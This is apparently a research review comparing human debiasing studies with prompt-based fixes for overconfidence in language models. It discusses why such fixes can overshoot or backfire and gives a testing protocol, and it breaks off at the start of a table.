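Even a perfect report of a model's internal state can be a poor guide to which answers to check. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examined Gemma 3 27B's activations just before it answered hard factual questions. The activations explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% of the variation in its confidence from token probabilities, much more than either measure could explain of the other. But they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.62 for token probability.

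Most of the evidence on activations comes from small models. Miao and Ungar studied models with seven or eight billion parameters, and *Wired for Overconfidence* studied two with three billion, plus a check on one with seven billion. Mazzaccara and colleagues examined a single model with four billion parameters and its reasoning turned off. Kumaran examined two larger models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Sarfati and colleagues also found that probes were better calibrated than stated confidence in GLM-4.5-Air, which has more than 100 billion parameters. Outside researchers can test how changes in the prompt affect the stated number in closed models such as GPT-5.2, but they can't check whether accuracy and confidence follow separate directions in the activations.

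## When have corrections of human overconfidence worked, and when have they reversed?

Many prompt fixes, including Chhikara's answer options, copy methods that psychologists first tried on people. The human results suggest which methods are worth testing on models and how a method meant to lower confidence might raise it, but they can't show how a model will respond.

Writing down reasons against an answer, practicing with feedback and listing missing facts have all reduced overconfidence in people, though usually only modestly. The evidence is much weaker for the best-known reversal, in which a long list of counterarguments strengthened people's belief.

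### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten scored questions, people chose an answer and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. For the next ten, they first listed reasons for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason. This took about three minutes a question.

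| Measure | Plain questions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Mean confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (points) | +9.1 | +2.8 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| Calibration score | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution | 0.009 | 0.018 |

Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, or about two thirds. Only 2.3 of those points came from lower confidence, and the other four came from more correct answers. The fall in confidence was statistically reliable, but the rise in accuracy was not reliable by itself. Similarly, when step-by-step reasoning improves calibration in language models, much of the improvement comes from better answers.

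The last two rows of the table come from a standard way of splitting the Brier score. With $\bar y$ for overall accuracy and the same bins as for ECE,

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\bar y(1-\bar y)+\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{n}(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2-\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{n}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2$$

The middle term is the calibration score, which works like ECE but squares the distances. The last term is resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between answers given with high and low confidence, so higher is better. Of the total improvement of 0.037, calibration contributed 0.017, accuracy 0.012 and resolution 0.009 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The gain in resolution was too uncertain to show that people had become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

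A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested which reasons mattered. People chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason against it, or one of each, before stating their confidence. For comparison, each group also answered questions without writing reasons.

| Reasons written | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting | +9.8 → +9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
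| One against | +7.4 → +5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | +6.7 → +5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Writing a reason for the answer did almost nothing, presumably because people think of those reasons anyway. Writing a reason against it reliably improved the calibration score. Writing one of each did not reliably improve the score, which surprised the researchers. This doesn't show that a supporting reason cancels the benefit of an opposing one, because the score improved by 0.006 in both groups and the study never compared them directly. None of the three groups showed a statistically reliable fall in overconfidence, so a single counterargument had a small effect at best.

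People also found it hard to write reasons against their own answers. Koriat and colleagues had to drop 11 of the 66 people in the "against" group because they mostly wrote reasons in favor. When people wrote one reason for and one against, the reason against often just qualified the supporting reason instead of raising a separate point. Having 44 more people write both reasons before choosing an answer didn't help.

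In the ratings from the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer rose with the total strength of their reasons for it (a correlation of 0.56) and of their reasons against the other answer (0.37). Oddly, it was unrelated to the strength of their reasons against their own choice (0.00) or for the other answer (0.03). So listing objections seems to have made people less confident in general, without making them especially doubtful of the answers with the strongest objections.

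A cautious instruction could produce much the same result, and two of the three researchers later suspected something like this. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) observed that few methods had worked against overconfidence, and that the successful ones seemed to be "directive in character". People who are asked for objections or given feedback may simply take it as a hint to lower their confidence. If so, these methods could produce underconfidence on easy questions, where confidence is already about right or too low.

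### Considering the opposite

Researchers can test whether a method does more than hint that people should be less biased by comparing it with an explicit request to be less biased. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) made this comparison in *Considering the opposite*, which reports two experiments with 150 participants. In the first, people with firm views on capital punishment read mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. People in this situation tend to find fault with the study that contradicts them and become more convinced of their original view.

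In the first experiment, the researchers told one group to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and another to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. The second experiment applied the same idea to a different bias, the habit of testing a guess about someone's personality by asking questions likely to confirm it. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

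This is good evidence that a specific mental task can have a larger effect than a general instruction, even when the general instruction makes the desired result more obvious. It applies less directly to overconfidence, because the experiments measured how people judged and gathered evidence, not whether their stated probabilities matched their accuracy.

Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after learning an outcome that one would have predicted it, found a similar pattern. Koriat and colleagues recount that Fischhoff found in 1977 that neither urging people to work harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it, but that it shrank greatly when people wrote a short explanation of how the opposite outcome could have happened. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer extended the method to anchoring and found that experts' estimates moved less toward a suggested number when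 the experts listed arguments against it.

### Practice, feedback and training

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each session. Overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, and the calibration score fell from 0.015 to 0.005. Nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a three-session version produced the same pattern.

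That speed suggests the lesson was simple. Someone who discovers that their "90%" answers are right only 75% of the time can write lower numbers from then on without learning which answers are weak. That skill should transfer poorly to tasks that need a different adjustment. As expected, the training carried over only modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Similarly, the game record that Fang and colleagues gave to models did not suit every later test.

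People learn different things from different kinds of feedback. When Stone and Opel (2000) trained people to judge slides of artworks, feedback about the trainees' own performance improved their calibration, while teaching them about the art improved their discrimination. The "right" and "wrong" labels in most model experiments are closer to feedback about performance.

Broader training has improved forecasting. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Some forecasters took a training module of less than an hour, which included lessons on using base rates, combining estimates and reviewing past mistakes. Each year, their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters.

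The Brier score rewards knowledge as well as calibration, so this improvement is not purely a reduction in overconfidence, and the study can't show which part of the module produced it. In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the prompt to start from a base rate improved models' Brier scores by about 5%, but a change that small could be due to chance. A test with 100 questions could easily miss a benefit as large as the one people got from training.

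### Listing what one doesn't know

Thinking of reasons against an answer draws on what a person already knows, but Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) argued in *Known Unknowns* that people become overconfident mainly because they overlook what they don't know. In their first study, people wrote down their thoughts while answering two-option trivia questions, and those who thought more about missing information were less overconfident.

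In two further studies, the researchers asked people to list unknowns before stating their confidence. This reduced overconfidence substantially, and by more than asking them to consider the alternative answer did. It lowered confidence on topics where people had been overconfident, but did not change it where they had been well calibrated or underconfident.

This selective effect is the most useful of the human results for prompts, because a uniform cut in confidence can't produce it. The effect makes sense because people who know less have more gaps to find when asked what they're missing. Suppose two people judge which of two cities has the larger population. Someone who has recently read both figures will struggle to name a missing fact that matters, but someone guessing from the cities' fame may realize that they know neither figure, nor whether the suburbs count.

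However, a person who firmly believes a false fact can't list it as something they don't know, because they are unaware of the gap in their knowledge. Language models have the same problem.

### When ten counterarguments were worse than two

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reported that ten counterarguments worked worse than two. Students read a passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers also told some of the students who had won, naming the British to half of this group and the Gurkhas to the other half.

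The students then listed either two or ten ways the losing side could have won. In the first experiment, they estimated the losing side's chance of victory. In the second, they estimated what chance they would have given the winner if they hadn't known the result. The table shows the winner's estimated chance in both experiments, which for the first is 100% minus the students' estimate for the losing side.

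| Condition | Experiment 1 (56 students) | Experiment 2 (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Not told who won | 45% | 48% |
| Told, no list | | 58% |
| Told, asked for two counter-thoughts | 55% | 54% |
| Told, asked for ten counter-thoughts | 76% | 68% |

In the second experiment, knowing the result raised the estimate by ten points, which is ordinary hindsight bias. Asking for ten counter-thoughts raised it by ten more. Asking for two lowered it by four points, which was well within chance, so the experiment shows that a short list did no harm, but not that it helped.

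Sanna and colleagues explain the reversal by how hard the task felt. People asked for ten ways to lose a battle run out of ideas (they managed seven on average in the first experiment and nine in the second), and they take the difficulty as evidence that there were few ways for the war to have gone differently. Thoughts that are hard to produce feel like weak support for their conclusion, and this feeling outweighs the greater number of thoughts. Students who rated the task as harder did give the actual outcome a higher probability, with a correlation of 0.78.

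This idea, known as the ease-of-retrieval account, comes from a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues. People who recalled 12 times they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six.

A long list may also backfire because of what it contains, however easy or hard it was to write. The first two ideas are probably the best ones, and later ones such as "assassination attempts on British commanders", an example from the study, may make the whole case look far-fetched. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change how hard the task feels without changing the list. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* asked for four or 12 thoughts about how a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. The long list strengthened hindsight bias, except when people blamed the difficulty on their own ignorance. *Accessibility experiences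 and the hindsight bias* had people tense their brow muscles while thinking, as they might during hard mental work, and found a similar reversal.

A language model can write ten objections about as readily as two, and it's unclear what in a model would correspond to a feeling of effort. But a model's eighth objection could easily be as weak as a person's, so an explanation based on weak objections would carry over to models more naturally than one based on effort.

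### The same pattern in confidence

Hindsight bias concerns an outcome that people already know, so it differs from being too sure of an answer that may be wrong. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, looked for the same pattern in confidence about the future. They asked 227 psychology students about an exam, some four weeks ahead, some a few minutes before it and some after they got their grades. Most listed either three or 12 things that might lead them to do well or badly before rating their chance of success.

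Students who made no list were more confident four weeks before an exam (8.2 on an 11-point scale) than just before it (7.0). Four weeks ahead, thinking of three ways to fail lowered confidence to 6.9, and trying to think of 12 ways to succeed lowered it to 7.0. Minutes before the exam, students who thought of 12 ways to fail were more confident (8.0) than those who made no list (7.0).

The paper didn't directly test that last figure, which appears to show the reversal a prompt writer should worry about, a long search for reasons to doubt that ends in more confidence. It tested whether the students with long lists were as confident as those who had made no list four weeks earlier, and found no difference. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the one-point rise over students without a list falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, as each group had only about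 11 people. The analysis also didn't compare individual students' confidence with their grades, so it can't show whether the extra confidence was unjustified.

*Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports three later studies in which ease of retrieval didn't affect eyewitnesses' confidence in what they remembered, or any other judgment relevant to testimony. The researchers then repeated the original assertiveness experiment with 661 people and did not replicate its result. In three of the four studies, people did feel the difference in difficulty, so the usual explanation for a failed replication, that the task wasn't hard enough, doesn't account for most of these results.

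### Can the reversal be trusted?

Lawrence Sanna's record is a serious problem for the hindsight experiments. He resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after questions about his work. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013) reports the retraction of a paper on changing feelings of ease in judgments of the past. According to the notice, the data were invalid and Sanna alone was responsible.

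The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack treats the 2002 hindsight paper as unretracted, but advises against relying on it. In *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a post on his blog Replication Index, he examined nine effects from Sanna's papers that had been included in a review of the field. All nine were larger than one standard deviation, far above what other researchers usually find. Schwarz replied in the comments that he had no reason to doubt the pattern of the hindsight results, since many other studies were consistent with it. He added that the theory predicts the direction of an effect, not its size, and that he hadn't been present when Sanna ran the experiments.

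The evidence would be stronger if other researchers also found a reversal, and *Belief perseverance the role of accessible content and accessibility experiences* (2010) may be one such case. It compared few and many reasons in two studies of whether people hold on to a belief, and reported results consistent with the ease account. But most of the support Schwarz has in mind comes from wider research on ease of retrieval, and psychologists now disagree about whether that effect exists.

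Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, combined 263 studies. In attempts to reproduce the standard effect on closely related judgments, the average correlation was 0.25, which is moderate. Their preferred estimates, which correct for disappointing results often going unpublished, were 0.16 and 0.19. In the studies that measured feelings of ease, those reported feelings accounted for about half of the effect. So even on this favorable reading, something else contributes to the effect, and weaker arguments near the end of a long list could explain part of the rest.

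Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalyzed the same data and gave more weight to larger studies. The corrected effect disappeared (0.006, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.05), partly because seven data points, each based on fewer than ten children or adults, had raised the earlier estimate. A new analysis of published papers also gave a result close to zero.

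Schimmack is a combative critic, and corrections for unpublished studies depend heavily on their assumptions. The large replications are stronger evidence than either analysis. The one with 661 people failed, and another, on a representative sample of 1,323 American adults, also found no effect on assertiveness. People's views of their own assertiveness may be unusually hard to shift, and ease could still matter for judgments where they have no fixed opinion, such as hindsight about an obscure war. Still, asking for two counterarguments and never ten is not an established rule for people, let alone for language models.

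### Scenarios that add up to more than 100%

Another reversal doesn't depend on difficulty. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises meant to loosen experts' attachment to their favorite predictions. Specialists judged the chances of broad outcomes for Canada, including Quebec's departure, and for Japan. They also worked through detailed scenarios that could lead to each outcome.

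The exercise made many futures seem possible, as intended, but also made too many seem likely. Some experts gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than one. Tetlock found this mainly among "foxes", his name for experts who draw on many ideas. Foxes generally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, but their open-mindedness left them more willing to believe each new story.

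An invented example shows why this is a problem of confidence. An expert gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After imagining each in detail, the expert raises them to 60%, 45% and 35%, which add up to 140%. Confidence in the leading outcome has risen by ten points, although the exercise was meant to lower it. Dividing each figure by 1.4 brings the total back to 100% and gives 43%, 32% and 25%. The exercise did make the expert favor the first outcome less strongly, but this shows only when the probabilities have to add up to 100%.

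Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models make a similar mistake when asked for their confidence in each exam answer separately. Asking for several alternatives therefore seems safer when the list includes every possible answer and the prompt requires their probabilities to add up to 100%.

### Thinking the opposite or getting feedback

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, compared three of these methods on the same task. Participants predicted people's incomes and stated how confident they were. One group had to think of why the opposite answer might be right, another treated each prediction as a bet, and a third received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. A control group had no help. Participants received no AI advice in this comparison, so that its effects would not be mixed with those of the methods.

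Thinking the opposite and feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy than in the control group, but betting did not. People found thinking the opposite more complicated and mentally demanding, and they liked it less. Feedback achieved a similar result with less effort, so it looks like the better choice when someone can check the answers. Thinking the opposite works even when no answers are available yet.

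A further experiment added advice from an AI system. People whose confidence had been corrected made better decisions and rejected good advice less often, but they did not get better at rejecting bad advice. This would be consistent with the correction mostly making people less sure of themselves, although the ECE figures that Ma and colleagues used can't confirm that it did. People who are less sure of their own answers will defer to the AI more often, which helps only when the AI is right.

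## Which conditions turn a correction into its opposite?

A correction that works on average can still make particular judgments worse, in people and in language models. The most likely reason is that whoever makes the correction doesn't know how large the error is, or whether there is one. This explains overshoot well, including new errors where confidence was already accurate. It is a weaker explanation for reversals, where confidence rises when the correction should lower it. Reversals probably have a further cause, such as the model copying a number or producing reasoning that adds support for its answer.

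### Correcting an error of unknown size

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke listed what people need to undo an unwanted influence on their judgment. People must be aware of the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust by that amount. In passages that Econlib (2010) quotes, they review experiments that warned people about a bias. Some warnings removed the bias, some had no effect, and others led people to correct too little or too much.

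Priming is one example. People who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. If they realize that something arbitrary put kindness in their minds, they often correct in the right direction but too far, and rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would.

Richard Petty and Duane Wegener developed a fuller theory, the flexible correction model. Its main claim is that people adjust for the bias they believe they have rather than their actual bias. A later review, *The Flexible Correction Model* (Chien, Wegener and colleagues, 2014), calls these beliefs "naïve theories". *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) describes three ways a wrong belief can do harm: people who overestimate a bias will overcorrect, people who correct for a bias they don't have will create one, and people who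 mistake a bias's direction will make it larger.

A little algebra shows when a correction of the wrong size is still worth making. Let $b$ be the true error in a stated confidence, positive if the confidence is too high, and let $\hat b$ be the amount someone takes off. The remaining error is $b-\hat b$, so the squared error falls by

$$b^2-(b-\hat b)^2=\hat b\,(2b-\hat b)$$

A correction reduces the error in a confidence score only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the error. If a score is 10 points too high, subtracting 15 points improves it, leaving it 5 points too low. Subtracting 25 points leaves it 15 points too low, which is worse than doing nothing. If the score was already right, any correction makes it worse.

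If $b$ is the mean error, the same formula gives the average improvement in the Brier score from a uniform cut across many questions. The 20-point cut in the earlier example of easy and hard questions barely improved the score because 20 is just under twice the mean error of 10.5 points.

### Correcting for a bias that isn't there

Petty and colleagues tested their theory on 56 students at Ohio State University. The students read a speech in favor of compulsory final exams, by a speaker who had either praised or insulted them in an interview. Half had reason to read closely, because the exams might start the next year. The other half learned that the exams were ten years away, and had to remember a seven-digit number while reading. Before asking for opinions of the exams, the researchers told some students in each half not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them.

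The table shows support for the exams, on a scale from −16 to 16.

| Students | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker | Advantage of being likable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted, no instruction | 12.14 | 6.00 | +6.14 |
| Attentive, no instruction | 9.00 | 8.43 | +0.57 |
| Both kinds, no instruction | 10.57 | 7.21 | +3.36 |
| Both kinds, told to ignore their feelings | 9.29 | 11.64 | −2.35 |

The instruction reduced the likable speaker's advantage by 5.71 points on average, and its effect did not differ reliably between distracted and attentive students. If the effect was the same in both groups, the instruction would have cut the distracted students' bias from 6.14 points to 0.43. But it would have given the attentive students, who had almost no bias without it, a bias of about 5 points in favor of the speaker who had insulted them.

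The theory predicts this, but the evidence is thin. Each of the eight groups had only about seven students, and the researchers didn't separately test the reversal in the attentive students. In the larger first experiment, with 120 students, the instruction removed the speaker's effect and reversed it only slightly. The researchers didn't ask about confidence in either experiment.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

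Even someone who knows the size of an error may choose a remedy that doesn't address its cause. In 1991 the psychologist Hal Arkes grouped errors by three kinds of cause and suggested a remedy for each:

- People may use a poor strategy because a better one takes more effort. Making them accountable for the result can help. However, according to *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach*, the researcher Richard Larrick pointed out that this works only if they already know the better strategy.
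- Associations in memory may bring one-sided evidence to mind. People who have just imagined an outcome, for example, judge it more likely. The remedy is an instruction that leads them to other evidence, such as considering the opposite.
- People may respond unevenly to equal changes, as when a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. *An indirect debiasing method* lists remedies such as changing the point of comparison or rewording a loss as a gain.

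Threatening a model with punishment in a prompt is an attempt at accountability, and it can't help a model that doesn't know which of its answers are wrong. By contrast, step-by-step arithmetic removed most of the error on Jhang's Bayesian problems, presumably because the models could already do the calculation but weren't doing it. These parallels are conjecture, and Arkes's scheme has its own difficulties. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing* describes later findings that a single bias can have several causes, which makes it hard to choose one remedy. Overconfidence in language models probably has several causes too.

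*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) seems at first to show that the same kind of instruction helps with some errors and worsens others. The study gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B questions with a detail that might bias the answer, such as a story about a competitor's recent failure, then repeated the questions with an instruction to think carefully, use only objective facts and evaluate every option fairly. The table shows some of the largest changes among 30 biases in judgment.

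| Bias | "Accuracy" without instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control (overestimating one's influence on events) | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| Framing effect (answering differently when the same facts have different wording) | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect (selling investments that have gained and keeping those that have lost) | 82.4% | 62.8% |
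| Hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to immediate rewards) | 42.8% | 21.8% |

The 21-point drop for hyperbolic discounting doesn't show that the models became more impatient. For these biases, Huang and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it matched the same model's answer without the biasing detail. The comparison answers appear to come from plain prompts without the corrective instruction. If so, an instruction that changed every answer, with or without the biasing detail, would lower the score even if it removed the bias completely.

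Suppose a model gives a project a 70% chance of success whether or not it reads about the competitor, and the instruction lowers its answer to 50% in both cases. Reading about the competitor still has no effect, but the model is now counted as inaccurate because its answer no longer matches the original 70%. To rule this out, the researchers would need to add the instruction to both versions of the question.

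The largest drops are too big to be chance, but the gains are less certain. By a rough calculation that assumes 100 questions per model for each bias, chance alone could produce gains of this size among 30 biases.

The study's biggest success is also hard to interpret. In opinion surveys, the models chose the first option about 78% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance, and the debiasing prompt improved the study's measure of independence from position by 40.5 points. But in the paper's example, this prompt both tells the model that the order is random and reorders the options. A model that always preferred the same option would then choose the first one less often even if it ignored the statement about order. The experiment shows that debiasing instructions can change answers a great deal, but it is weak evidence that they make biases worse, and it doesn't measure stated confidence.

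### A direction without a size

The theories and the experiments on models together suggest five conditions that could make a prompt fix backfire. All five are hypotheses, and no published experiment seems to have compared them.

One condition is that the prompt tells the model to lower its confidence but not by how much, as "Be cautious" does. SteerConf's very cautious prompt lowered GPT-3.5's confidence a lot on every question set, including those where the original calibration error was much smaller. The milder cautious prompt didn't specify an amount either, and it hardly lowered confidence at all.

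When an instruction doesn't specify how much to lower confidence, its wording determines the reduction, regardless of how overconfident the model is. This doesn't always cause overshoot, but a strong instruction will overshoot when the model is only slightly overconfident.

This explanation would be less plausible if a bare request for caution lowered a model's confidence most on the questions where it was most overconfident. Walters and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had people list what they didn't know, but the length of such a list can indicate how large the correction should be, which is information a bare instruction doesn't give a model.

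### An error that is absent on these questions

A prompt can also correct for an error that a model doesn't make on the questions it is asked, much as the attentive students seem to have corrected for a bias they didn't have. The clearest evidence in language models comes from research on stereotypes. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used a set of questions called BBQ. Some of the questions can be answered from the text provided, while for others the right answer is "unknown" because the text doesn't contain enough information. The table shows the effect of adding a short debiasing phrase.

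| Model | Right when the text lacks the answer | Right when the text gives the answer | "Unknown" when the text gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.6% → 93.2% | 89.1% → 52.7% | 7.1% → 44.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.9% → 90.0% | 77.3% → 17.1% | 13.4% → 77.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.9% → 57.7% | 44.0% → 33.3% | 31.2% → 42.4% |

The phrase helped when caution was appropriate but did harm when the text had already answered the question. In a separate test, Llama 2 labeled more than 90% of unbiased answers as biased, so it probably couldn't distinguish answers that needed the correction from those that didn't.

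The usual bias score can hide this harm because it ignores "unknown" answers. On questions where the text gave the answer, Mistral's bias score improved from 4.7 to 3.1 while its accuracy fell from 77% to 17%. Huang and colleagues also found a 5.9-point improvement from debiasing prompts on BBQ, but they measured it only on questions where declining to answer was correct.

Some results on stated confidence look similar. The record of a practice game worsened gpt-oss-20B's ECE on arithmetic, and a threat made Qwen2.5 even less confident when it was already underconfident. However, gpt-oss-20B's ECE was so close to zero that almost any change would have raised it, so the harm to well-calibrated models is partly to be expected.

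A better test would compare the confidence gap on questions where the model is overconfident with the gap on questions where it is well calibrated. If an instruction lowers confidence by about the same amount on both sets, it is correcting an error that doesn't exist on the well-calibrated set. If it lowers confidence only on the overconfident set, this explanation is wrong for that instruction.

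### A number to copy

Including a number in the prompt can increase the overconfidence it was meant to reduce. In the earlier example, the model shifted its confidence toward its own average accuracy, which made it more confident on the hard questions, where it was already overconfident.

The evidence is mixed on whether models adopt the numbers in their prompts. The smallest Gemma model copied scores from the examples, and debating models told that their chance of winning was exactly 50% initially gave that figure on average. But three base models gave high scores after seeing middling ones, and example probabilities near 50% didn't bring forecasts closer to 50%.

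The most direct test would change only the number in a sentence, for example from "You get 60% of these right" to "You get 90% of these right." If the model's stated confidence stayed the same, copying the number could not explain a reversal. If its confidence rose with the number, the model might be copying it or treating it as evidence.

Telling a model to ignore an example score may not be enough. In *The effects of mental contamination on the hindsight bias*, Marks and Arkes (2010) told people in eight experiments to disregard information. Whether people succeeded depended on source confusion, or uncertainty about where the information had come from. Clearly labeling example scores as invented might therefore help a model ignore them, but this is a guess.

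### More support for the same answer

A prompt that asks a model to reflect can lead it to produce more arguments for the answer it has already given, which would increase its overconfidence instead of reducing it. The best evidence comes from debates, where models became more confident on average as they wrote speeches for their own side. Their confidence rose much less when they were also prompted to consider how their opponent could win.

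Evidence from people supports this explanation less. In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, writing a reason in favor of an answer left overconfidence almost unchanged, probably because people had already thought of those reasons. A model that answers immediately may not have produced any reasons before being prompted for them, so they could affect its confidence more, but nobody has shown this.

Extra text may also raise a model's confidence regardless of its content, as the sentence about talking to a toaster did in three small models. To separate this effect from that of added support, a researcher could have a model answer a question and then write a paragraph supporting either that answer or one it rejected. If confidence in the original answer rose equally in both cases, added support would not be the cause.

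### A cost in accuracy

Finally, a prompt can widen the confidence gap by making the answers worse. The full SteerConf method lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on arithmetic. The "unknown" answers on BBQ are a more extreme case. The study didn't measure confidence, but if a model gave those answers with high confidence, a prompt meant to make it careful would have caused more confident errors.

But lower accuracy can't explain every case of harm. In one experiment, three exemplars worsened the calibration of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on trivia, though they couldn't affect its answers because the model stated its confidence in response to a separate prompt. The same design can test other prompts. If calibration is just as bad when the answers stay fixed, the prompt's effect on accuracy isn't the cause.

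### Which explanations carry over from people?

The account based on the wrong size of correction is the most likely to apply to models, because its algebra holds for any stated probability, regardless of who or what produces it. People and models may also both rely on general beliefs about their errors because neither can observe those errors directly. Petty and colleagues note that people often can't report how they made a correction, and Xiao and colleagues found that models have hardly any special knowledge of their own accuracy. A prompt such as "You tend to be overconfident" gives a model a theory of its bias that may be wrong for the question at hand.

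But the algebra shows only what happens after a model cuts its confidence, not why it cuts by a certain amount. In the flexible correction model, people correct according to how biased they believe they are, and no experiment has shown that language models do the same. A researcher could ask a model how overconfident it is on a set of questions, then see whether a cautious instruction lowers its confidence by that amount. If estimated overconfidence and the drop in confidence were unrelated across models and question sets, the psychological part of the theory would probably not apply, even if overshoot still occurred.

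People and language models also differ in motivation. The speaker in Petty and colleagues' experiment had worked at the University of Michigan, which beat Ohio State at football partway through the study. Students who took part after the game said they made less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, and the correction instruction had no effect on them. A language model has no obvious equivalent to this resentment, so when a correction fails in a model, the cause may be different, such as limited ability.

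Methods from human research can also work in models, even without the mechanism that made them work in people. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) turned five ways of reducing prejudice into three-step procedures. One asks the model to imagine someone who contradicts a stereotype, and another asks it to take the perspective of the person being stereotyped. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B, having a model revise its first answer with one of these procedures, with or without extra training, reduced bias more on average than any of 11 existing methods.

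These results count against any general claim that debiasing prompts backfire. In Llama 3.1 8B, all five procedures worked about equally well, although they rely on different processes in people. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from steps they share, such as identifying a specific assumption and revising it. Reasoning accuracy mostly held up, but the researchers measured it on separate tests, which wouldn't show whether the model answered "unknown" unnecessarily when asked about people.

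The ease account is the hardest to apply to language models, because it depends on people feeling that a long list of counterarguments is difficult to write. A similar effect in models is still possible, because they learn from human writing, in which "I can't think of any other reasons" often suggests a weak case. A model might respond to signs of difficulty in the text without experiencing any difficulty itself.

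An experiment could separate the effect of ease from the effect of weak arguments. A researcher would give a model a finished list of ten objections to its answer and say that the list had been either easy or hard to write. If the model were more confident when told that the same list had been hard to write, something like the ease account would apply to models. If the remark made no difference but replacing the last eight objections with weaker ones raised confidence, the quality of the arguments would be the better explanation.

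## How can a prompt fix be tested, and what can replace it?

You can test whether a prompt fix backfires without knowing why. A few hundred questions with known answers are usually enough to compare two prompts on one task, as long as the comparison doesn't rely on a single average. The graded answers from this test can also replace the prompt fix, because they show how far the model's stated confidence is from its accuracy.

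### A step-by-step test

1. Choose one model version and one task, and record both. Providers update their models, and a fix that helped one version may hurt the next.
2. Set aside questions with known answers that played no part in writing the prompt.
3. Run the old and new prompts on the same questions with the same settings. Also run the old prompt with an irrelevant sentence added, since extra text alone can change stated confidence.
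4. Count the replies that contain no readable confidence score.
5. For each prompt, calculate accuracy, the signed gap, the Brier score and AUROC.
6. Repeat the calculations for easy and hard questions separately. Sort the questions by subject, exam level or results from an earlier run. Sorting them by whether the model was right in this run would make every "hard" answer wrong by construction.
7. Reword both the fix and the request for confidence, and run the test again.
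8. When comparing several prompts, choose the best one on half of the questions and test it once on the other half.

The last step guards against luck. If someone tries 20 useless prompts and accepts any result that chance would produce at most 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to work. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of prompts, which gives 0.25% here, also reduces this risk but makes real improvements harder to detect.

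A bootstrap estimates how much of the difference between two prompts' scores could be due to chance. The researcher draws 400 questions at random from a set of 400, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference on that draw. After repeating this a few thousand times, the researcher uses the middle 95% of the differences as a margin of error. Each draw keeps a question's results under both prompts together, so variation in question difficulty largely cancels out.

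The margin of error for an AUROC depends as much on the number of wrong answers as on the number of questions. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 from 90 right answers and 9 wrong ones has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. With 900 right answers and 90 wrong ones, it is about 0.04.

### A better average and a worse group

Suppose a model answers 90% of 300 easy questions and 60% of 100 hard questions correctly. A new prompt changes its stated confidence but not its answers.

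| Prompt | Stated on easy / hard | Gap on easy (points) | Gap on hard (points) | Pooled ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
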